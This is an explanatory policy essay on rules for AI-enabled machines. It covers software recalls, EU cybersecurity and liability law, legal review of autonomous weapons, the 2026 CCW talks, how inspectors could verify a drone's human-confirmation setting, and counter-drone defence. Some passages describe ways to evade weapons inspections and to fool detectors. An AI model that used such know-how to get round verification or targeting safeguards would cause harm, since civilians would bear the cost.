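NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system led to a recall of 2,031,220 cars in the United States in December 2023. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more warnings and checks on the driver's attention, so owners did not have to visit a garage. After the Jeep hack in 2015, Fiat Chrysler had posted its update to owners on USB sticks.

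The update was quick, but it may not have been enough. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation after identifying 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The share of machines updated is therefore a weak measure of a software recall's success. The regulator also needs to compare crashes per mile before and after the update.

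Reports on other machines contain less detail. US drone operators flying under the FAA's standard commercial rules must report a serious injury, or damage above $500 to someone else's property, within ten days. American employers must report a workplace death within eight hours and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. The employers' reports have no standard field for the software version, so a researcher cannot tell whether two injuries involved the same model. They also leave out near misses, so there is no federal record when a worker jumps clear of a truck. Western Australia's mining regulator, by contrast, published a report on a near miss involving two haul trucks so that other mines could learn from it.

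### The EU's rules on cybersecurity and liability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network or another device. As of December 2026, only part of it applies. Since 11 September, makers have had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting and any severe security incident affecting the product. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

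The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to design products securely and provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. The Act does not apply to cars, which have their own cybersecurity rules, to aircraft certified under EU aviation law, or to products made exclusively for defence. It will probably cover a factory camera and a small consumer drone. Because the Act is a security law, it does not require a maker to report that its detector misses kneeling workers if no attacker was involved.

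The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by a product. It applies to products that makers place on the market after 9 December 2026. Until then, the 1985 directive still governs new sales. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI models, as a product. A maker can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to provide a security update needed to keep the product safe.

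The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume the product was defective, though the maker can try to rebut this. An injured warehouse worker may therefore gain access to logs that the truck's maker would prefer to keep private. Some makers might respond by recording less, which is a good reason to make event recorders compulsory for dangerous machines. The directive does not help victims who cannot identify the maker, or cases where the maker has no assets within the court's reach.

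### When support ends

Many industrial machines last longer than five years. When the maker stops providing updates, the old model keeps running, and secure boot prevents anyone else from installing a corrected one. The maker could hand its signing key to a repair company, or release a final update that lets owners install their own software. Either would keep machines running safely for longer, but the final update would also let owners remove the runtime monitor. That risk is acceptable for a parcel-counting camera, but for a driverless truck, the maker should transfer the key to a company that takes over its safety duties, or the owner should retire the truck.

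## Rules for autonomous weapons and how far they can be checked

The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act both exempt products made exclusively for defence, so neither requires the maker of an attack drone to test its model or report a fault. Armies instead follow treaties and their own policies. The hardest cases are autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

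### Legal review of new weapons

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out much of the law that protects civilians in war. Under Article 36, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must decide whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

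Suppose an army wants a drone that finds and attacks military trucks. Its lawyers start with a description of the drone, the army's plans for it and the test results. They check whether any treaty bans this type of weapon and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. They also check whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target, because the law forbids weapons that hit troops and civilians alike. To answer that, they need to know how often the detector mistakes a civilian truck for a military one where the army will fly the drone. They can approve the drone, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns.

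No outside body checks the review, and the state does not have to publish it. Only a minority of the treaty's parties have made a regular review procedure public. Lawyers also judge a weapon by its expected use, so a drone they approved for open desert can later be used over a city. It is also unclear how much a drone's software must change before the drone counts as a new weapon. Adding a detector that recognises new kinds of target surely ought to count, but a front-line unit could train and install one in a day, long before any lawyer knew about it.

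### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires the weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and a commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target may be exercising enough judgment.

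Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before development and again before the forces receive them. They look for evidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the commander's limits on time and place, and if it cannot, it must break off the attack or request input from a person. Testers must check it again after changes to its software.

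The senior review does not apply to weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, or to supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming fire. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. A drone that homes in on a truck its operator has picked is therefore exempt from the review, even if it has the same chip and detector as a drone that needs the review because it finds its own truck.

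A defense secretary can rewrite the directive because it is department policy, not a statute, though Congress has required notice within 30 days of any change. The political pressure is towards speed. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand for an "AI-first" fighting force.

### The UN talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines such weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

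On 29 October the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, adopted a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December. Opposition has grown since December 2024, when only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the Assembly's resolution on these weapons.

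The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, gives a better measure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Its count still overstates support, because it includes states that are only open to negotiating a treaty.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with two proposed timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument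 with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". In 2023 he had asked for such a treaty by the end of 2026.

Delegates settled for less than a treaty mandate in the early hours of 21 November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wants new law, who told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems about right, because the experts now have to write something, but the United States and Russia can still refuse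 to make it law, and no army has to change anything before 2029 at the earliest.

### A new treaty or existing law

Supporters of a treaty argue that states wrote the laws of war before machines could make targeting decisions. The law requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. A detector that outputs "truck, 91%" does not make this comparison, and no existing rule specifies how much of the judgement a person must make, or how long before the strike they must make it.

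Russia contends that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must take account of states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Both positions have some merit. An indiscriminate attack is already illegal whether a person or a program picked the target, and the commander who ordered it can go to prison. Rules about new technology also often fail to cover the ways it is later used. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes how states outlawed poison gas before the First World War only when it came from projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack used canisters, which the ban did not cover.

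A general duty to obey the law does not help much if two armies can interpret it in opposite ways. One may require a person to confirm every strike while another sends out a drone with a list of target types, and both can claim to comply. A treaty could at least settle which practice is lawful.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, has asked since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot predict well enough. It would allow other autonomous weapons if the types of target, area, duration and number of strikes were limited and a person could step in. During the conference, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control". Three days after the conference ended, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric repeated this message to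 the UN Security Council (ICRC, 2026).

The ICRC's position is the most useful of these for small on-device models, because it distinguishes a drone that attacks tanks from one that attacks people. But armies at war are hard to persuade to accept it. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control works best on weapons that armies do not value highly. For example, armies have followed the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which few of them ever needed.

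Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs about 670 drones for 100 to reach their targets without the software, and about 130 with it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies a guidance module for $300 per drone. Most of the gain comes from helping a drone reach a target that a person has already chosen, so a ban on drones that choose their own targets would reduce an army's effectiveness less than these figures suggest.

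The states that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, so that no single state could veto it. Other treaties were negotiated this way, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine ban after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A treaty without the main drone powers might still influence what other countries buy and what their courts punish.

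### One setting between waiting and striking

Any rule also needs some way to tell whether an army follows it. Consider a drone with a camera, a radio and a small detector:

1. The detector finds a truck and gives it a confidence score of 0.91.
2. The targeting program compares the score with a minimum of 0.80 and accepts the truck as a possible target.
3. The program reads a setting. If the setting is "confirm", the drone sends a picture to its operator and circles until the operator approves. If it is "automatic", the drone steers into the truck.

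The camera, chip, model, motors and warhead are the same in both cases. More generally, Lamberth and Scharre note that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, because nobody can see the software from outside.

An inspector with full access could connect a cable and read the setting, but a technician could change it after the inspector left. At two minutes per drone, ten technicians could switch 2,000 drones in under seven hours. By comparison, a state that cheats on a missile limit has to build more missiles, which takes months and is easier to see.

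The setting can also fall between "confirm" and "automatic". A drone might attack unless the operator objects within five seconds, or wait for approval only while its radio link works. In the second case, the enemy can remove the human from the decision by jamming the link. A drone that aborts whenever it loses its link is easier to defend in court but much less useful at the front, so an army under heavy jamming has a strong reason to change that default.

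Lamberth and Scharre suggest two technical answers to the problem of quick software updates. Inspectors could install devices that report every software change, or the state could build the permitted behaviour into hardware that nobody can rewrite. Both would work on a cheap chip. A small separate circuit could arm the warhead only when it receives an operator's signed approval, for example. But the army owns the drone and the signing keys, and can replace the circuit. Few armies would let an inspector read the detector, because the inspector would also learn how to fool it. Lamberth and Scharre call inspections a weak option until someone solves the update problem.

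Inspectors could also look at things that are harder to change.

| What inspectors examine | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Antennas and radios | Without any link, nobody can approve a target in flight | The drone may be flying to fixed coordinates, and one with a radio may not wait for an answer |
| Payload | How much harm it can do and what kind of target the warhead suits | Who or what chooses the target |
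| Range and endurance | How large an area it could search | Whether it searches at all |
| Test records | Which settings the army tried and how often the drone chose wrongly | Any tests the army does not hand over |
| Recovered wreckage | Stored code, images and settings | What happened on other flights, and anything the army encrypted |

Range is the most practical of these limits for a treaty. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and sees a strip 200 metres wide can search up to 12 square kilometres in an hour, but only 2 in ten minutes. Inspectors could check a ten-minute limit by measuring the battery and the motors' power use, without reading any code. The limit would still allow the drone to operate without human control, but would confine its mistakes to a small area. An army could evade the limit by fitting a bigger battery, though this would require parts and add visible weight.

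Lamberth and Scharre take this approach further, suggesting that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all armed small drones, however simple their software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile so that nobody had to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. The suggestion was reasonable in 2023, but Steckler reports that Russia and Ukraine now each build millions of unmanned systems a year, and neither will give up its most common weapon to make a treaty easier to verify.

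The remaining options do little to control drones that choose their own targets. Rules on observable behaviour can work for a robot ship that must keep its distance from other vessels, because anyone watching can see whether it does. But observers can't apply such a rule to a drone strike on a truck, which looks the same whether a person or the software chose the target. Restrictions on chips work best on models that need a lot of compute to train, and a model that detects trucks needs almost none.

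### What recovered drones have shown since 2023

Wreckage from Ukraine mostly supports Lamberth and Scharre, since investigators could not tell from chips and missing modems who picked the target. But the unencrypted module from Zaporizhzhia let them read the drone's targeting code, which no state would have given an inspector.

Investigators cannot count on finding readable code again. Encrypting the storage would be cheap, and the publicity has given Russia a good reason to do it. Even with readable code, investigators would need the setting a drone flew with and a log of that flight to show that it chose its own target.

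In a long war, analysts can partly make up for these gaps by examining many wrecks. Suppose one in ten of an army's drones chooses its own targets, and analysts recover 30 readable modules. If the modules are a random sample, the chance that none of them is set to choose targets automatically is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Finding no such setting in any of the 30 would therefore be fair evidence that the practice was rare. However, the sample will not really be random, since drones that fail to explode may differ from the rest, and it would miss a rare but deadly experiment on one city.

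The analysts' own government would also have an interest in the result. Chemical-weapons inspectors deal with a similar problem by sending samples to laboratories in more than one country, and states could do the same with drone modules. They would need to copy the memory before anyone altered it and publish a hash of the copy, so that each laboratory could confirm it had the same data.

This kind of checking happens after people may have died, so it cannot prevent a first strike, but it could support sanctions or a prosecution. It might also encourage restraint, because Lamberth and Scharre argue that states obey arms agreements mainly because they fear the other side will answer a violation in kind. This deterrent works only if each side can find out what the other is doing.

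### The Swedish test and limits on place, time and target

In a test that news sites publicised in September 2026, a drone from the Swedish startup Scaleout used a Jetson Orin Nano to choose and strike a target inside an area that people had chosen. The drone relied on a map that people had drawn, according to Amir (2026) in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, although Downing described it as needing no human input.

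The test shows that a $399 board is enough for this, but it provides very little evidence of how often the drone would choose correctly. By the calculation for trials without failures, a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

Whether drawing the area counts as human control depends on what the people who draw it know. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the military trucks it flies over and mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for military trucks. The table compares two invented areas.

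| | Forest track behind the front | Road through a town |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks present | 5 | 1 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 20 | 60 |
| Military trucks the detector accepts | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Civilian vehicles the detector accepts | 1 | 3 |
| Share of accepted targets that are civilian | 18% | 77% |

Only the area differs between the two cases, not the model or its settings. A commander who knows the traffic on both roads can make an informed decision about the risk, and should probably reject both. If nobody has looked at the chosen area since the day before, the commander is only guessing at the risk.

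Time limits matter because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. If ten civilian vehicles an hour drive onto the forest track and stop there, after two hours there will be 40, and the civilian share of accepted targets will rise from 18% to 31%. The CCW already sets time limits for anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. A drone's battery runs out much sooner than that, so in this respect a drone compares well with a mine.

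Limits on target type work best for objects that are nearly always military, such as battle tanks or radar vehicles. They work badly for trucks and hardly at all for people, because a camera cannot reliably tell a fighter from a civilian or from a soldier trying to surrender. Steckler notes that drones also need to distinguish a working vehicle from a destroyed one. If the detector fails to do this, the drone is wasted on a wreck and may kill people clearing it.

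Defenders of such limits can compare these weapons to artillery. A gun crew picks a grid square and cannot recall the shell once it is fired, yet armies have long treated this as human control. The comparison holds for a drone that flies for a minute over ground the crew is watching, but not for one that searches for an hour, because the law requires attackers to cancel a strike if it becomes clear that the target is not military. If the drone has no communications link, nobody can cancel its strike, and its own detector would have to detect the error.

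Limits on place, time and target can amount to control if the area is small, someone has looked at it recently, few civilians are there and the target is plainly military. If any of these conditions is missing, the case for calling the limits control is much weaker. Limits also don't stop a commander from choosing badly. According to the investigators, people chose a gas station in a city as the place for the Zaporizhzhia drone.

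Having a person confirm a target does not always improve the decision. Steckler reports that some units reduce the quality of the pictures a drone sends back to make its transmissions harder to detect. An operator with three seconds to approve a blurred shape may add little to the detector's output. A rule that requires confirmation should therefore also cover what the operator sees and how long they have to decide.

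### Testing before and during a war

The Article 36 lawyers, the officials who apply the US directive and the commander with the map all need someone to measure error rates. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing cut from 94 staff to 46. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who wants the military to adopt AI faster, warned in August 2026 that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage soldiers from using AI systems and endanger their lives. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of tests that slow adoption.

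Testing these weapons is hard even for a full staff. Steckler estimates that the best detectors that run on small devices perform about 30% worse than versions that run in a laboratory. A test with clean vehicles on an empty range also leaves out the smoke, dust and enemy deception found on battlefields. US Marines got past one AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In Ukraine, both armies use inflatable and plywood decoys and cloaks that hide body heat.

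The number of trials needed is also a problem. To show that a drone picks a wrong target in fewer than one attack in 100, testers need about 300 trials without an error. At ten trials a day, that would take a month, and the developers may have retrained the detector by then.

Some American companies improved their drones by testing them at the front in Ukraine. Such tests provide realistic evidence quickly, and may provide the best evidence available for a drone that homes in on a tank its operator has picked. But a drone that chooses its own target can kill a civilian if it fails a test, and nobody may be watching. An army could require such a drone to fly for some weeks with its warhead switched off, recording what it would have attacked, before anyone enables the automatic setting. The drone would have to send the recordings by radio or return with them, and the army would need staff to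 review them.

Steckler also wants clear minimum requirements and teams that attack a system to find its faults. He writes that every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot. The reports from Zaporizhzhia contradict this. But it is probably true of nearly all drones in Ukraine, so armies still have time to build test programmes before self-targeting becomes common. Steckler expects them to have less time in a major war, when officials would shorten reviews.

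### Armed groups and physical defence

The laws of war bind organised armed groups as well as states, and courts can convict their members of war crimes. But the Article 36 duty to review new weapons binds only states. A group that builds drones in a garage has no lawyers to review them, no seat at the UN talks and no weapons depots for inspectors to visit.

Some armed groups respond to rules. Dozens have signed a pledge against anti-personnel mines organised by Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, usually because they hold territory or want recognition. A similar pledge on drones that target people might attract the same kind of group. States that arm a group are a better target for pressure because they have diplomatic ties and trade to lose, and export controls can raise the price of parts. None of this would have stopped Islamic State, which dropped grenades from shop-bought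 quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. A group like that can download a free detector that recognises trucks.

Once someone who ignores the law has a working drone, the people it threatens have to stop it physically or get out of its way. Until recently, jamming stopped many drones. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. According to Russia's defence ministry, missiles and guns shot down seven, and electronic warfare units took control of the other six. Those units could not take control of a drone that navigates by camera and has no radio.

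Losing one layer of defence lets many more drones through. Suppose that a jammer, an interceptor drone and a gun would each independently stop 70% of the drones that reach them. With all three working, 2.7 of every 100 drones get through. If the jammer has no effect, 9 get through. To get back to 2.7, the defender needs another gun or interceptor that works just as well. Guns and interceptors cost more per drone stopped than a jammer, which uses only electricity. An attacker whose drones cost $300 each can usually afford to send more.

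Many interceptors use small on-device models themselves. NATO demonstrated one AI-powered system, Merops, with live fire in Poland in November 2025. Autonomy is easier to justify in interceptors than in almost any other weapon, because the target is a machine and there are few civilians in the sky above a base under attack. A treaty that banned every weapon able to choose its own target would remove one of the best defences against armed groups that never agreed to it. The US directive's exemption for supervised defensive systems is a sensible model for any new protocol, provided the exemption covers only weapons that fire at incoming drones and missiles.

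Defenders can also use passive protection. In Ukraine they hang nets over roads and put up decoys, which waste the attacker's drones whether they fool a pilot or a detector. Towns far from the front have fewer options, since they cannot put a gun beside every gas station, and debris from a drone shot down over a street can also kill people. They can still warn and shelter people, and bury propane tanks or build walls around them.
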